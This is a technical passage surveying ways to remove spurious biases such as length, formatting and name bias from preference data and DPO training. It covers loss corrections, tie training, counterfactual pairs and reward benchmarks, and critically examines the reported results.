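Here $m$ is the margin, as before. The extra term is positive when the longer response won. It represents the part of the vote that a preference for length would explain, so the policy learns less from that pair. In the gradient, the pair's weight changes from $\sigma(-m)$ to $\sigma(-m-\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|))$. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and a margin of 0, a winner 50 tokens longer than the loser gets a weight of 0.38 instead of 0.5, and one 50 tokens shorter gets 0.62.

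The developer has to guess $\alpha$, and small errors matter. If annotators really add $a$ to the log-odds for each extra token, the policy learns a preference of $a - \alpha$ per token. If $\alpha$ is too high by 0.001 and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy's odds of writing the longer of two equally good answers fall by 63% when the answers differ by 100 tokens.

Park and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts. In the dialogue data, the chosen responses averaged 80 tokens and the rejected ones 76, yet ordinary DPO produced answers about twice as long as either. The implicit reward barely depended on length for responses in the dataset, but length explained 30 to 46% of its variance for the trained models' own answers. R-DPO kept answers close to their original length. Its win rates were nearly 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on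 summaries than those of DPO models trained with a larger $\beta$ to produce equally short answers.

### Comparing equal numbers of tokens

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that DPO would favour length even without biased labels. A response's implicit reward is a sum over its tokens, so a longer response contributes more terms. Their method, SamPO, draws the same number of tokens at random from each response, equal to the length of the shorter one:

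$$m_{\text{SamPO}} = \beta\sum_{t \in S_w}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w^t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w^t)} - \beta\sum_{t \in S_l}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l^t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l^t)}$$

The sets $S_w$ and $S_l$ hold the sampled positions, and each probability depends on the prompt and the earlier tokens. Suppose the winner has 300 tokens, the loser has 100, and training has raised every token's log-probability by 0.02. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO computes a margin of 0.4 from length alone, while SamPO computes 0. The gradient also changes, because SamPO pushes up the probabilities of 100 of the winner's tokens instead of all 300.

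To test the idea, Lu and colleagues picked 27,000 UltraFeedback pairs in which the chosen response was the shorter one. DPO on these pairs lowered a 13-billion-parameter model's average score on five benchmarks from 49.7 to 40.6. With SamPO, the score stayed at 49.7, so the model avoided the drop but gained almost nothing from the data.

SamPO does not consistently produce shorter outputs than DPO. On the full UltraFeedback data, the model's answers grew from 262 tokens to 372 with DPO and 339 with SamPO, while R-DPO with $\alpha = 0.01$ cut them to 250. On Reddit summaries, SamPO's outputs were longer than DPO's, at 70 tokens against 54. SamPO equalises the number of terms but doesn't change the preference labels, so if longer responses usually win, the policy can still learn to write them. A related loss in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) changes how the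 likelihood of a long response enters DPO, and shortened outputs by 10 to 40%.

### A bias that the loss estimates

Bias-Adjusted DPO (BA-DPO), the correction that Ferrara and colleagues proposed, puts a term in the same place as R-DPO's penalty but learns its size during training, and works for any feature that a program can detect. For a vote by annotator $k$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(m + \theta_k(\delta_w - \delta_l)\big)$$

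with $\delta$ and $\theta_k$ as in the simulated votes. The policy and the biases train together, and developers discard the biases afterwards.

In the earlier example about stale bread, the annotator picked the bulleted answer when the margin in its favour was 0.5, and DPO gave the pair a weight of 0.38. If the annotator has a bias of 1.0 towards lists, BA-DPO lowers the weight to $\sigma(-0.5-1.0) = 0.18$, because the bias explains much of the vote. If the same annotator had picked the plain paragraph, BA-DPO would raise the weight from 0.62 to 0.82. When both answers have a list, or neither does, the update is the same as DPO's.

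The biases start at zero. Each one rises while the feature wins more of that annotator's votes than the loss predicts, and falls while it wins fewer. With several features, each has its own bias parameter. There are three main ways to set the parameters up:

- The pooled variant uses one $\theta$ for everybody and doesn't need to know who cast each vote.
- The free variant gives every annotator a separate $\theta_k$.
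- The shared-mean variant writes $\theta_k = \bar\theta + \varepsilon_k$, a common average plus a personal deviation.

The free and shared-mean variants can represent the same biases, but the free variant learns much more slowly. Every discordant vote updates $\bar\theta$, while a free $\theta_k$ changes only with votes from its own annotator. Under plain gradient descent with equal numbers of votes per annotator, the average of the free parameters moves more slowly by a factor equal to the number of annotators. On MultiPref, which has 227 annotators, the free variant removed only 17% of the length that DPO had added. Assigning the votes to annotators at random gave 16%, so the annotators' identities had contributed nothing and the problem was slow learning.

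### What sets the final attribute rate

Speed matters because the votes cannot separate a shared bias from real value, so the loss is the same whether a shared preference ends up in $\bar\theta$ or in the policy. But at $\beta = 0.1$, moving 0.1 from $\bar\theta$ to the policy multiplies the policy's odds of producing the feature by 2.7.

By default, training starts from the reference policy with all biases at zero, and the bias parameters have a far higher learning rate than the policy (0.01 against 0.0000005 for the smaller model). They learn most of the shared preference before the policy does, so the attribute rate stays near the reference policy's. But this depends on the settings. Ferrara and colleagues also trained the smaller model with LoRA, which adjusts small added matrices instead of all the weights. When they raised the policy's learning rate fourfold, the share of the bias removed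 fell from 93% to 72% for woman-coded names and from 84% to 55% for black-coded ones. The bias parameter for woman-coded names ended at almost the same value in both runs. By then the policy had learned part of the preference, and the loss did not push the policy to unlearn that part.

A developer can instead choose a target rate $t$. If the policy now has the feature at rate $p$, the required change in implicit reward is

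$$c = \beta\left[\log\frac{t}{1-t} - \log\frac{p}{1-p}\right]$$

The larger DPO-trained model used woman-coded names with probability 0.967, so reaching 0.5 requires a change of −0.34. Ferrara and colleagues tried this correction on the smaller DPO-trained model, using its own answers and no annotators. They signed each answer with two names that differed in gender or race, included each pair in both orders, and added a fixed offset to the loss. The loss is then lowest when the model's preference between the names cancels the offset.

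With the offset adjusted for the short training run, the probability of a woman-coded name fell from 0.96 to 0.50, and that of a black-coded name from 0.99 to 0.47. But users might not have noticed much difference. In one of these balanced models, 69% of the sampled signatures still had a black woman's name, because the sampler kept drawing from a few common word pieces.

### Results on planted biases

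The main test used the signed corpus, with simulated annotators voting on the names. The table gives the probability of each kind of name and, in brackets, the share of DPO's shift that each method removed.

| Method | Woman-coded, smaller | Black-coded, smaller | Woman-coded, larger | Black-coded, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.498 | 0.517 | 0.465 | 0.521 |
| DPO | 0.964 | 0.991 | 0.967 | 0.986 |
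| BA-DPO, pooled | 0.549 (89%) | 0.608 (81%) | 0.492 (95%) | 0.555 (93%) |
| BA-DPO, shared mean | 0.542 (91%) | 0.595 (83%) | 0.491 (95%) | 0.552 (93%) |
| Group-DRO | 0.927 (8%) | 0.941 (11%) | 0.945 (4%) | 0.904 (18%) |
| EM-DPO | 0.923 (9%) | 0.702 (61%) | not run | not run |

BA-DPO removed most of the shift without lowering the judge's scores, and its KL divergence from the reference model was about two-thirds of DPO's. Results were similar on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, where BA-DPO removed 90 to 94% of the shift. The simulated annotators, though, vote by the same formula that BA-DPO assumes.

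The smaller model kept more of the bias towards black-coded names. Ferrara and colleagues attribute this to the annotators who opposed those names, whose votes prevent a single shared parameter from capturing all of the average bias. But the larger model learned from the same votes and removed nearly equal shares of both biases, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Group-DRO and EM-DPO are designed to handle disagreement between annotators. Group-DRO gives more weight to whichever group of annotators the model currently fits worst. All three classes of annotators favoured woman-coded names, so reweighting them could not have made the votes neutral.

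EM-DPO sorts annotators into hidden types and trains a policy for each. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a companion step, MinMax-DPO, that chooses a strategy to minimize the largest regret of any group. Ferrara and colleagues used both with three types, but 54 to 58 of the 60 annotators ended up in one type. The 61% for black-coded names is also less impressive than it looks, because it came from mixing policies with opposite biases and had a margin of error of 33 points.

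*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports an argument from the EM-DPO work that two-way votes may not be enough to separate hidden groups and that annotators may need a third option. In the signed corpus, however, two-way votes were enough once the feature was named. The shared-mean variant's estimates of each annotator's bias had a correlation of 0.95 with the planted values for woman-coded names and 0.98 for black-coded ones. It predicted held-out votes between white-coded and black-coded names with 75% accuracy, which matched predictions from the planted biases themselves, compared with 65% for the pooled variant. Knowing who voted therefore helps to find biased annotators, but it barely changes the policy, which is never given the annotator's identity.

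In one run, Ferrara and colleagues named only the gender bias and left the racial bias uncorrected. BA-DPO then removed just 28% of the shift towards woman-coded names, and black-coded names stayed at 0.986. The policy had concentrated on names that were both woman-coded and black-coded, so learning the racial bias also restored much of the gender bias. This is only one run, but it shows that omitting one bias can undo much of the correction for another.

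### Results with real annotators

For MultiPref, the table gives each model's average answer length and held-out gap. The gap is usually positive when a model shares the annotators' bias.

| Method | Tokens, smaller | Gap, smaller | Tokens, larger | Gap, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 289 | | 310 | |
| DPO | 385 | 0.126 | 378 | 0.095 |
| BA-DPO, pooled | 341 | 0.019 | 344 | 0.034 |
| BA-DPO, shared mean | 335 | 0.001 | 347 | 0.046 |
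| R-DPO, α = 0.005 | 311 | −0.040 | 317 | −0.038 |
| SamPO | 421 | 0.088 | 383 | 0.061 |
| Group-DRO | 390 | 0.122 | 381 | 0.097 |

DPO added 96 tokens to the smaller model's answers and 68 to the larger one's. BA-DPO removed about half of this added length, and the gap shrank to between 0.00 and 0.05. Group-DRO again changed almost nothing. SamPO made the smaller model's answers 36 tokens longer than DPO's. Its failure to remove the bias is unsurprising because it doesn't change the votes, but this doesn't explain why the answers got longer.

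Some of the length that BA-DPO left in place may come from its rule that a response counts as long only if it has at least 1.5 times as many words as its partner. In 73% of the votes, one response was at least 1.25 times as long as the other, and the longer one won with log-odds of 0.91. At a ratio of 1.5, the figures are 58.7% and 0.99. In the votes between these two thresholds, the longer response must have won about 65% of the time. BA-DPO treated those pairs as equal in length, so the policy could still learn from them that longer is better. The reference policy may also have been biased already, and BA-DPO keeps whatever bias the reference has by default. Ferrara and colleagues had fine-tuned the reference on the responses that won most votes, and long responses won more often.

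R-DPO removed more of the added length, 77% for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. Ferrara and colleagues call this an overcorrection, but a gap of −0.04 is only weak evidence of one. They tested only two values of $\alpha$, and a smaller one might have matched BA-DPO. The experiment shows that BA-DPO can make a reasonable correction without this tuning, which is useful, but not that it beats a well-tuned penalty.

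The other value, $\alpha = 0.02$, gave much worse results. Answers shrank to 138 tokens, and their judge score fell below the reference's. Ferrara and colleagues call 0.02 the published strength, but Park and colleagues used 0.02 and 0.05 for summaries of about 35 tokens, and 0.005 and 0.01 for dialogue. MultiPref's texts are longer, so one response could plausibly exceed another by 150 tokens. At that difference, $\alpha = 0.02$ corrects for a bias of 3.0 in log-odds, but the preference for long responses in the votes is only about 1.0.

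The Markdown rate in those short answers rose to 0.70, compared with 0.62 for DPO. Ferrara and colleagues conclude that the pressure towards length had moved to formatting. They may be right, but the length-matched rate is unreliable for a model that writes so few long answers. At $\alpha = 0.005$ the rate was 0.634, well within the margin of error of DPO's 0.618.

When Ferrara and colleagues named Markdown as the biased feature instead, BA-DPO reduced the smaller model's gap from 0.066 to 0.004 or less and halved the larger model's. Its Markdown rate stayed close to the reference's, but DPO had hardly raised it either.

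### Adjusting for where a vote came from

Causal DPO corrects for the setting in which people voted rather than a feature of the response. In *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) consider confounders, which are factors that affect both the prompt and the label. In Anthropic's dialogue data, the confounder is whether annotators were testing for helpfulness or harmlessness. In the Stanford Human Preferences data, which uses Reddit votes, it is which of 18 communities a post appeared in.

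If a confounder $u$ is recorded, a standard formula called backdoor adjustment estimates how people would vote if the setting had no connection with the prompt or the responses:

$$p(L \mid \text{do}(x, y_1, y_2)) = \sum_u p(L \mid x, y_1, y_2, u)\,p(u)$$

Here $L$ is the label, and "do" means fixing the prompt and responses from outside. The formula averages over the settings by how common each is overall, not by how common it is for that particular prompt. Le and colleagues implement it by inserting a description of a setting into the prompt and averaging the DPO loss over $K$ such settings:

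$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\log\sigma\big(m(x, u_j)\big)$$

The method's weakness is that its labels don't change with the setting. The formula depends on how people vote in each setting, but the training procedure draws settings at random and always keeps the recorded winner. A response that won in a harmlessness test is still labeled the winner when the prompt says the setting is helpfulness. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the best solution for every setting is therefore the one DPO would learn from the original votes. If the method helps, it may be because the varied prompts make training more robust rather than because it removes the confounding.

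Le and colleagues report that Causal DPO ranked held-out pairs more accurately than DPO in all six combinations of model and dataset, by 0.8 to 5.9 points. The scores are all multiples of 1/256, which suggests a test set of 256 pairs and an uncertainty of about ±6 points per score. The test labels also come from the same settings as the training labels, so a model that stopped relying on the setting might not predict them better.

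The win rates are not consistent either. With one AI judge, Causal DPO beat DPO in five of the six combinations, mostly by 2 points or less. In the sixth, the largest model on Anthropic's data, it lost to both DPO and another variant. For that same model on the Reddit data, one judge put Causal DPO half a point ahead of DPO and another put it 14 points ahead. Le and colleagues planted no bias and report no repeated runs, so it's hard to say how much confounding there was to remove or whether the method removed any.

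### Who decides what counts as bias

These methods correct only biases that a developer has already identified. SamPO and R-DPO correct for length. Causal DPO assumes that the data records every confounder, and BA-DPO requires a program that can detect the biased feature. None of them would correct a preference for confident answers unless someone suspected it and found a way to measure it.

Calling a feature a bias is also a value judgement, since a developer who treats length as a bias may remove detail that people wanted. BA-DPO's estimate can't be used to determine how much of the preference for length was justified, because the split between bias and policy depends on how fast each one learns. On MultiPref, the bias parameter for length ended at about 0.8 in the smaller model, below the 0.99 in the raw votes.

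Ferrara and colleagues accept that the choice is normative and say the people affected should take part in it. They point out that anyone can check a stated target by measuring the model's outputs, whereas the reference policy's rate is an accident of its earlier training. They also suggest that a small set of votes from annotators known to be unbiased could fix the shared level. That would help, but someone would still have to decide which annotators are unbiased, which for length involves the same normative choice.

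Ordinary DPO also makes a value choice, so the objection isn't a reason to go back to it. DPO is BA-DPO with every bias fixed at zero, so it treats every preference that annotators share as a sign of quality. That is clearly wrong for a random signature, where a target of equal rates is easy to defend. Length and formatting have no such neutral rate, so a developer who corrects for them should report which rate they chose and why.

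## Adding or removing pairs to weaken the bias

A developer can also change the training pairs and keep the loss the same. They can add pairs that contradict the link between a feature and the labels, or remove pairs whose labels created that link. DPO or reward-model training then runs as usual.

### Ties with random labels

Moya and colleagues proposed tie training, which adds ties to the preference data. A tie is a pair of equally good responses that differ in a spurious feature, and the one labeled "chosen" is picked at random.

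Randomly labelling ties trains the model to treat the two responses as equally good. Suppose a tie contains a list version and a prose version of one answer, and the model's margin in favour of the list is 1. If the random label marks the list as preferred, the update pushes the model towards lists with a strength of 0.27. If it marks prose as preferred, the update pushes the model away from lists with a strength of 0.73. The average is a push of 0.23 against lists, which shrinks to zero as the model becomes indifferent between the two versions. Randomly flipping labels on ordinary pairs would also weaken the preference for quality, but random labels on ties don't, because both responses have the same quality.

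The labels have to be random, because ties in which prose always won would create a bias against lists. In a small set, random labels can still favor one format by chance. If coin flips decide 100 ties, one of the two formats wins at least 60 of them about 6% of the time. Adding each tie twice, once with each label, would avoid this.

### How far the spurious weight shrinks

The equilibrium equation for DPO shows why ties resist only the spurious feature. Let $\kappa$ be the share of ties in the data, and let $R$ be the average squared feature difference in ties divided by that in ordinary pairs. The ties have random labels, so they add nothing to the mean differences. They also have no quality difference, so the only entry of the second-moment matrix that they raise is the spurious feature's own. In the earlier two-feature example, the equations become

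$$v_q + \rho\,v_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu_q, \qquad \rho\,v_q + \Big(1 + \frac{\kappa R}{1-\kappa}\Big)v_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu_s$$

Only the coefficient of $v_s$ in the second equation has changed. For spurious features that all vary equally and independently, Moya and colleagues proved that

$$\frac{\|v_s^{\text{with ties}}\|}{\|v_s^{\text{without}}\|} \le \frac{1-\kappa}{(1-\kappa)+\kappa R}$$

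If $R = 5$, the bound is 0.64 when 10% of the data are ties, 0.32 when 30% are, and $0.5/(0.5+2.5)$, or one sixth, when half are. As the share of ties grows, the weight approaches zero but never reaches it.

In the example, making half the data ties with $R = 5$ raises the quality weight from 1.67 to 1.95 and cuts the spurious weight from 1.10 to 0.17. Training now multiplies the policy's odds of writing the version with more of the spurious feature by 1.2 instead of 3. The quality weight rises because training attributes less of quality's effect to the spurious feature. Without that feature, it would be 2.00.

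### Results for neural networks and hotels

The bound was derived for a log-linear policy, so Moya and colleagues also tested ties on the neural network described earlier. The two options in each tie had the same quality features, but all the spurious features were reversed. When ties made up a quarter of the data, the accuracy gap between pairs where the spurious features agreed with quality and pairs where they conflicted fell from about 70 to 45 percentage points. In separate runs that reversed the correlation at test time, accuracy rose from about 25% to 70%. Ties helped only as the dataset grew, because most of the error in small datasets came from having too few pairs.

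They then added ties, which are pairs of hotels nearly equal in quality, to the data for the hotel model, up to 30% of the total. In high-contrast ties, one hotel had the most attractive values for all seven irrelevant fields and the other had the least attractive. In low-contrast ties, the fields still followed quality, so they differed little. The table gives accuracy on 2,000 test pairs for each relationship between the irrelevant fields and quality.

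| Training data | As in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 92.25% | 74.00% | 64.20% |
| High-contrast ties | 92.40% | 82.85% | 86.70% |
| Low-contrast ties | 91.20% | 81.85% | 76.90% |

High-contrast ties cut the errors on the reversed set from 36% to 13% without lowering accuracy on familiar pairs. But accuracy still differed between the three columns, so some dependence remained. The order of the hotels also still mattered, as accuracy on the reversed set was 81% when hotel A was better and 93% when hotel B was better.

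The 74.00% in the first row may be slightly wrong, because the published figures for hotels A and B separately are 74.48% and 77.81%, both above the overall score. The improvement with the correlation removed may therefore be smaller than 9 points.

Over five seeds, accuracy on the reversed set rose from 64.1% without ties to 86.4% when ties made up half the data. About half of that gain, 11.4 of 22.3 points, came from the first 10% of ties. The ties were added to 5,000 ordinary pairs, so the models with ties also trained for longer. Adding the same number of ordinary pairs instead would have been a useful control.

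### Choosing which ties to add

If a model is already indifferent between the two responses in a tie, training on that tie changes nothing. *Selective Tie Learning*, from October 2026, develops this observation into a way to choose among ties. Moya and colleagues measure a model's reliance on spurious features by the average squared contribution of those features to its margins. They then ask how much this quantity would fall if one tie $j$ joined the training data with a small weight. For a log-linear policy, the answer is proportional to

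$$A_j = \frac{\beta}{2N}\tanh\Big(\frac{m_j}{2}\Big)\,a_j$$

Here $N$ is the number of ordinary pairs and $m_j$ is the model's margin on the tie. The alignment $a_j$ measures whether the resulting push would reduce the model's current reliance after the other weights have readjusted. $a_j$ and $m_j$ can have opposite signs, in which case the tie increases that reliance. In simulations, the formula predicted the measured effects of single ties with an error of about 4% and almost always gave the correct direction.

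Computing $a_j$ takes gradients and an estimate of the loss's curvature, which are expensive for a language model. The margin needs only the probabilities of the two responses under the trained and reference policies. If the feature differences in the ties have a bell-shaped distribution with the same pattern as in ordinary pairs, the expected influence is proportional to $m_j\tanh(m_j/2)$. A tie with a margin of 2 is then worth about 76 times as much as one with a margin of 0.2. This leads to a cheap procedure:

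1. Train a model on the ordinary pairs.
2. Build a pool of ties and compute the model's margin on each.
3. Keep the ties with the largest margins, ignoring the sign, and label them at random.
4. Train a new model from the original starting point on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties.

Moya and colleagues tested this on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with 5,000 ordinary pairs and a pool of 2,000 ties, using three seeds. One task was a new version of the hotel problem. In the other, the safe response was always better but usually had more copies of one emoji. The last row for each task gives the average squared margin on held-out ties, which would be zero for a model that ignored the feature.

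| Task and measure | No ties | 500 random ties | 500 ties by margin | All 2,000 ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels: accuracy, correlation reversed | 30.5% | 74.6% | 92.1% | 95.3% |
| Hotels: accuracy, correlation removed | 73.4% | 85.7% | 92.9% | 95.8% |
| Hotels: squared margin | 27.38 | 5.12 | 1.38 | 0.48 |
| Emojis: accuracy, correlation reversed | | 59.3% | 68.4% | 75.5% |
| Emojis: accuracy, correlation removed | 71.1% | 77.5% | 81.3% | 84.0% |
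| Emojis: squared margin | 20.69 | 5.15 | 2.05 | 0.70 |

On hotels, 300 selected ties beat 750 random ones on the reversed set. On emojis, it took 500 selected ties to beat 750 random ones. In a simulated linear model, 100 selected ties did as well as about 300 random ones. In a small neural network, 500 selected ties beat 1,500 random ones. The margin rule matched the full influence calculation on hotels and did better on emojis.

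Removing the shortcut lowered accuracy on familiar emoji pairs from 96.1% to 92.6% with the full pool. This is expected because counting emojis helps predict the label in those pairs.

Restarting from the original model in step 4 also matters. When Moya and colleagues continued training the biased hotel model with all 2,000 ties, its accuracy with the correlation removed rose to 86.9%, but its squared margin on ties also rose, from 27.38 to 32.75, which accuracy alone would not have shown. Continued training did help with very small sets, reaching 67.3% on the reversed hotel set with 100 selected ties, against 55.9% for a fresh start.

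Using the whole pool still gave the best results. Selection requires an extra training run if no biased model exists yet, so it may save little when a program can make ties for free. Selection is more useful when ties need human checking, since people can check only the selected ones.

### When a supposed tie is not equal

People need to check ties made from natural text because the two versions may differ in quality. Small differences in random directions do little harm. Moya and colleagues simulated ties whose average squared quality difference was 0.1, compared with 5 for the spurious features, and the ties still removed most of the spurious weight. Differences that always go in the same direction do more harm. The table uses the two-feature example again, with half the data as ties and the same two averages.

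| Ties added | Quality weight | Spurious weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.67 | 1.10 |
| Exactly equal | 1.95 | 0.17 |
| Unequal, in random directions | 1.77 | 0.18 |
| Version with the feature always slightly worse | 1.97 | 0.40 |
| Version with the feature always slightly better | 1.86 | −0.05 |

When the version with the feature is always slightly worse, the spurious weight ends up more than twice as high as with exact ties. The labels train the model to rate a worse response with the feature as equal to a better one without it, which it can do only by giving the feature positive weight. This could easily happen in practice, since people chose the version with jargon only 21% of the time in the counterfactual pairs described earlier. Using those pairs as ties would train a model to treat jargon as making up for lost clarity.

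Annotators' votes are not a safe way to find ties if the annotators share the bias. If they all add 1.0 in log-odds to longer responses and split evenly on a pair, the longer response must be worse by 1.0 in other respects. A model that learns to be indifferent on such pairs learns exactly the annotators' bias. Evidence that two responses are equal has to come from how someone built them, or from judges without the bias.

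The margin rule makes it more likely that the training data will include bad ties, where one response is actually better. A model may have a large margin on a supposed tie because it relies on the spurious feature or because the tie is bad, and choosing the largest margins selects both kinds. The hotel and emoji ties had equal quality by design, so those tests could not reveal this problem.

### Adding pairs in which the feature loses

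Counterfactual augmentation trains a reward model to penalise a feature by adding pairs in which only the rejected response has it. Bharadwaj and colleagues took Skywork pairs in which neither response had the feature, asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, and left the chosen response unchanged. They made 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each feature, added 250 ordinary examples for lists and for jargon, and trained their four existing reward models on this data for three more passes.

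The table shows the changes in percentage points on their counterfactual test pairs. Skew is how often the models prefer the version with the feature, and miscalibration is how often they disagree with the human majority.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |
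| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while scores on RewardBench hardly changed. But the improvement is clear only for jargon and vagueness. For lists and sycophancy, the reward models had not favoured these features more than people did, so lowering the skew moved them further from human preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this overcorrection, though both increases in miscalibration could be due to chance.

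This method can overcorrect because the feature loses in every added pair. Ties stop changing the model once it rates both responses equally, but the added pairs keep shifting it against the feature for as long as training continues. A developer therefore has to limit the number of pairs or passes and check the skew during training.

In the added pairs, GPT-4o rewrote only the rejected response, so a model could also learn to penalise any trace of GPT-4o's rewriting. A control set in which GPT-4o rewrote the rejected responses without adding the feature would show how much of the change this explains.

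A single reward model can be corrected for several features at once. With 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness, the skew fell from 60.1% to 45.2% for length, from 47.5% to about 23% for jargon, and from about 61% to 38.5% for vagueness. RewardBench scores dropped by about 0.9% on average.

### Perturbing the data with discovered biases

A developer may not know which features to penalise. BiasScope, the system behind the rewritten benchmark pairs described earlier, searches for them automatically. It gives an AI judge pairs whose rejected responses contain known biases, collects the judge's mistakes and explanations, and has a stronger model suggest which biases caused the mistakes. It keeps a suggested bias if adding it to the wrong answers in a second benchmark raises the judge's error rate.

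Lai and colleagues then used the biases they had found to rewrite the rejected responses in a cleaned version of UltraFeedback. They trained two models with DPO on the original and the rewritten data and measured how often each model picked the wrong response on RewardBench.

| DPO training data | Mistral 7B: errors | Llama 8B: errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3% | 21.5% |
| Original UltraFeedback | 20.6% | 23.2% |
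| Rewritten UltraFeedback | 13.3% | 20.3% |

Mistral did much better with the rewritten data than with the original, and Llama did slightly better. Much of this improvement came from undoing the damage of ordinary DPO, since both models ended only about a point better than with no DPO. Both still did worse on safety questions than before training, with Mistral's error rate rising from 13.6% to 20.2% and Llama's from 13.5% to 15.4%.

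RewardBench is also not an independent test, because BiasScope had found the biases by studying the models' mistakes on the same benchmark. The experiment doesn't show whether the models became less sensitive to the biases themselves. Scores on counterfactual pairs would show this.

### Neutral pairs from other prompts

RRM, a method for training reward models that Liu and colleagues published in 2025, makes tie-like pairs without anyone having to name the biased feature. It takes two responses written for other prompts and treats them as equally good for the current one. If the prompt asks why bread goes stale, a bulleted guide to tax forms and a paragraph about volcanoes are both useless, whatever their length or format. RRM gives these pairs a soft label, a target of 50% for each response, instead of picking the preferred response at random.

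Moya and colleagues point out that their theory does not cover such pairs, because the two responses usually differ in content as well as style. The guide to tax forms might be accurate while the paragraph about volcanoes is full of errors. Training a model to be indifferent between them could weaken its preference for accuracy along with its preference for lists. A large model may avoid this by learning that quality doesn't matter when both answers are off-topic, but it could also learn that lists don't matter in that case and still favour them in relevant answers. Moya and colleagues could not test this in their linear simulations, which had no prompts.

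### Finding and removing biased labels

Instead of adding pairs, researchers can look for the labels that caused the bias. Deleting every pair that contains the feature is simple but can discard more than half of the data, as it did for bold text and lists. Min and colleagues searched for individual labels in data where they had flipped some labels to favour length or sycophancy.

One detector of suspect labels uses influence functions, which also underlie the scores in *Selective Tie Learning*. An influence function estimates how giving one training pair more weight would change the reward model's loss on a separate set of clean pairs. If the loss would rise, the pair's label is suspect. The result depends heavily on the clean pairs. For length bias, the detector's score fell from 0.80 to 0.62 when the clean pairs came from another dataset.

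A score of 0.80 means that if someone picks one flipped and one unflipped pair at random, the flipped one looks more suspicious 80% of the time. Even with this score, most of the pairs that look suspicious can be unflipped when few labels are wrong. The length set had 15,000 pairs, of which about 980 were flipped. If the scores of flipped and unflipped pairs follow bell curves of equal width, the 1,500 most suspicious pairs would include about 400 flipped ones and 1,100 unflipped ones. Deleting all 1,500 would lower the share of flipped labels from 6.6% to 4.3%. Reversing their labels instead would increase the number of wrong labels, because it would correct about 400 and make about 1,100 wrong. With a score of 0.62, the 1,500 most suspicious pairs would include fewer than 200 flipped ones.

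The clean pairs also determine which pairs look suspicious. If concise responses always win in the clean set, as they do in the one for length, a pair in which a longer response won fairly can also raise the loss, so deletion may remove good evidence along with the bias.

### What a developer must know first

The methods differ mainly in what a developer needs before starting.

| Method | What the developer needs |
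|---|---|
| Tie training | A known feature and a way to change it without changing quality |
| Selective Tie Learning | The same, plus a model trained on the ordinary pairs |
| Counterfactual augmentation | A known feature, a way to add it, and evidence that the model favours it too much |
| BiasScope's rewritten pairs | A benchmark with reliable labels and a strong model to suggest and write in the biases |
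| RRM's neutral pairs | Responses to other prompts |
| Influence-based removal | Clean pairs that resemble the training data |

Ties work best for a signature or an emoji because a program can make exact ones and they cannot overshoot by much. Exact ties are hard to write for length. Counterfactual augmentation does not need them, but the developer has to use human votes on pairs of different lengths to decide how far to lower the preference for length. When nobody knows which feature causes the bias, BiasScope can suggest candidates, and the developer can build ties around each one to test whether the model relies on it.

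## Testing a mitigation beyond a reward benchmark

After correcting a loss or a dataset, a developer can easily check the result by scoring the model on a public reward benchmark. The score can show whether the correction damaged the model's ability to recognise good answers, but not whether a policy trained with the correction has stopped relying on the feature or now relies on a different one.

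### What the benchmarks measure

*RewardBench* (2024), the most widely used of these tests, contains about 3,000 prompts on chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning, each with a better and a worse response. A reward model's score is the share of pairs it ranks correctly. The same test can score a DPO-trained policy using its implicit reward. RM-Bench (2024) has a similar format but focuses on subtle differences in content and on style. Its style-controlled accuracy is meant to measure whether a reward model can identify the better response when style doesn't indicate which one is better.

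*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test than RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts. About 70% are unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots, so a model is less likely to have trained on them. In five of the six domains (factuality, precise instructions, maths, safety and staying on topic), the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%, compared with 50% when there are only two responses. Leading reward models score about 20 points lower than on RewardBench.

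The sixth domain, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if every right answer outscores every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong is larger than the spread among the right answers. Scores of 5 for red, 4 for green and 1 for brown would pass. These ties test whether a model has arbitrary preferences between right answers. Unlike the ties in tie training, they don't isolate a feature such as length.

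### The case for a benchmark score

Scoring a few thousand fixed responses takes far less compute than training a policy, and every reward model scores the same responses. Malik and colleagues could therefore compare more than 100 reward models.

They also tested whether the scores predict how well a reward model performs in best-of-N sampling. For each question in seven standard evaluations, they drew 16 answers from one language model, used each of 113 reward models to select the highest-scoring answer, and measured the quality of the selections. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its selections was 0.87. Scores in the maths domain were especially good predictors of results on maths and coding. A developer who needs a reward model for best-of-N sampling can therefore use the benchmark to narrow the choice.

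But the 113 models ranged from weak to strong, and a correlation over such a wide range can be high even when the strongest models are ranked poorly. All the answers came from the same language model. The test measured the quality of the picks, so two reward models with the same score could still differ in how much they favour lists.

### When high scores do not carry over

Benchmark scores were much less predictive for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same starting policy with PPO. Low scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 produced similarly good policies. The comparison used the best checkpoint from several training settings, which may have hidden some differences.

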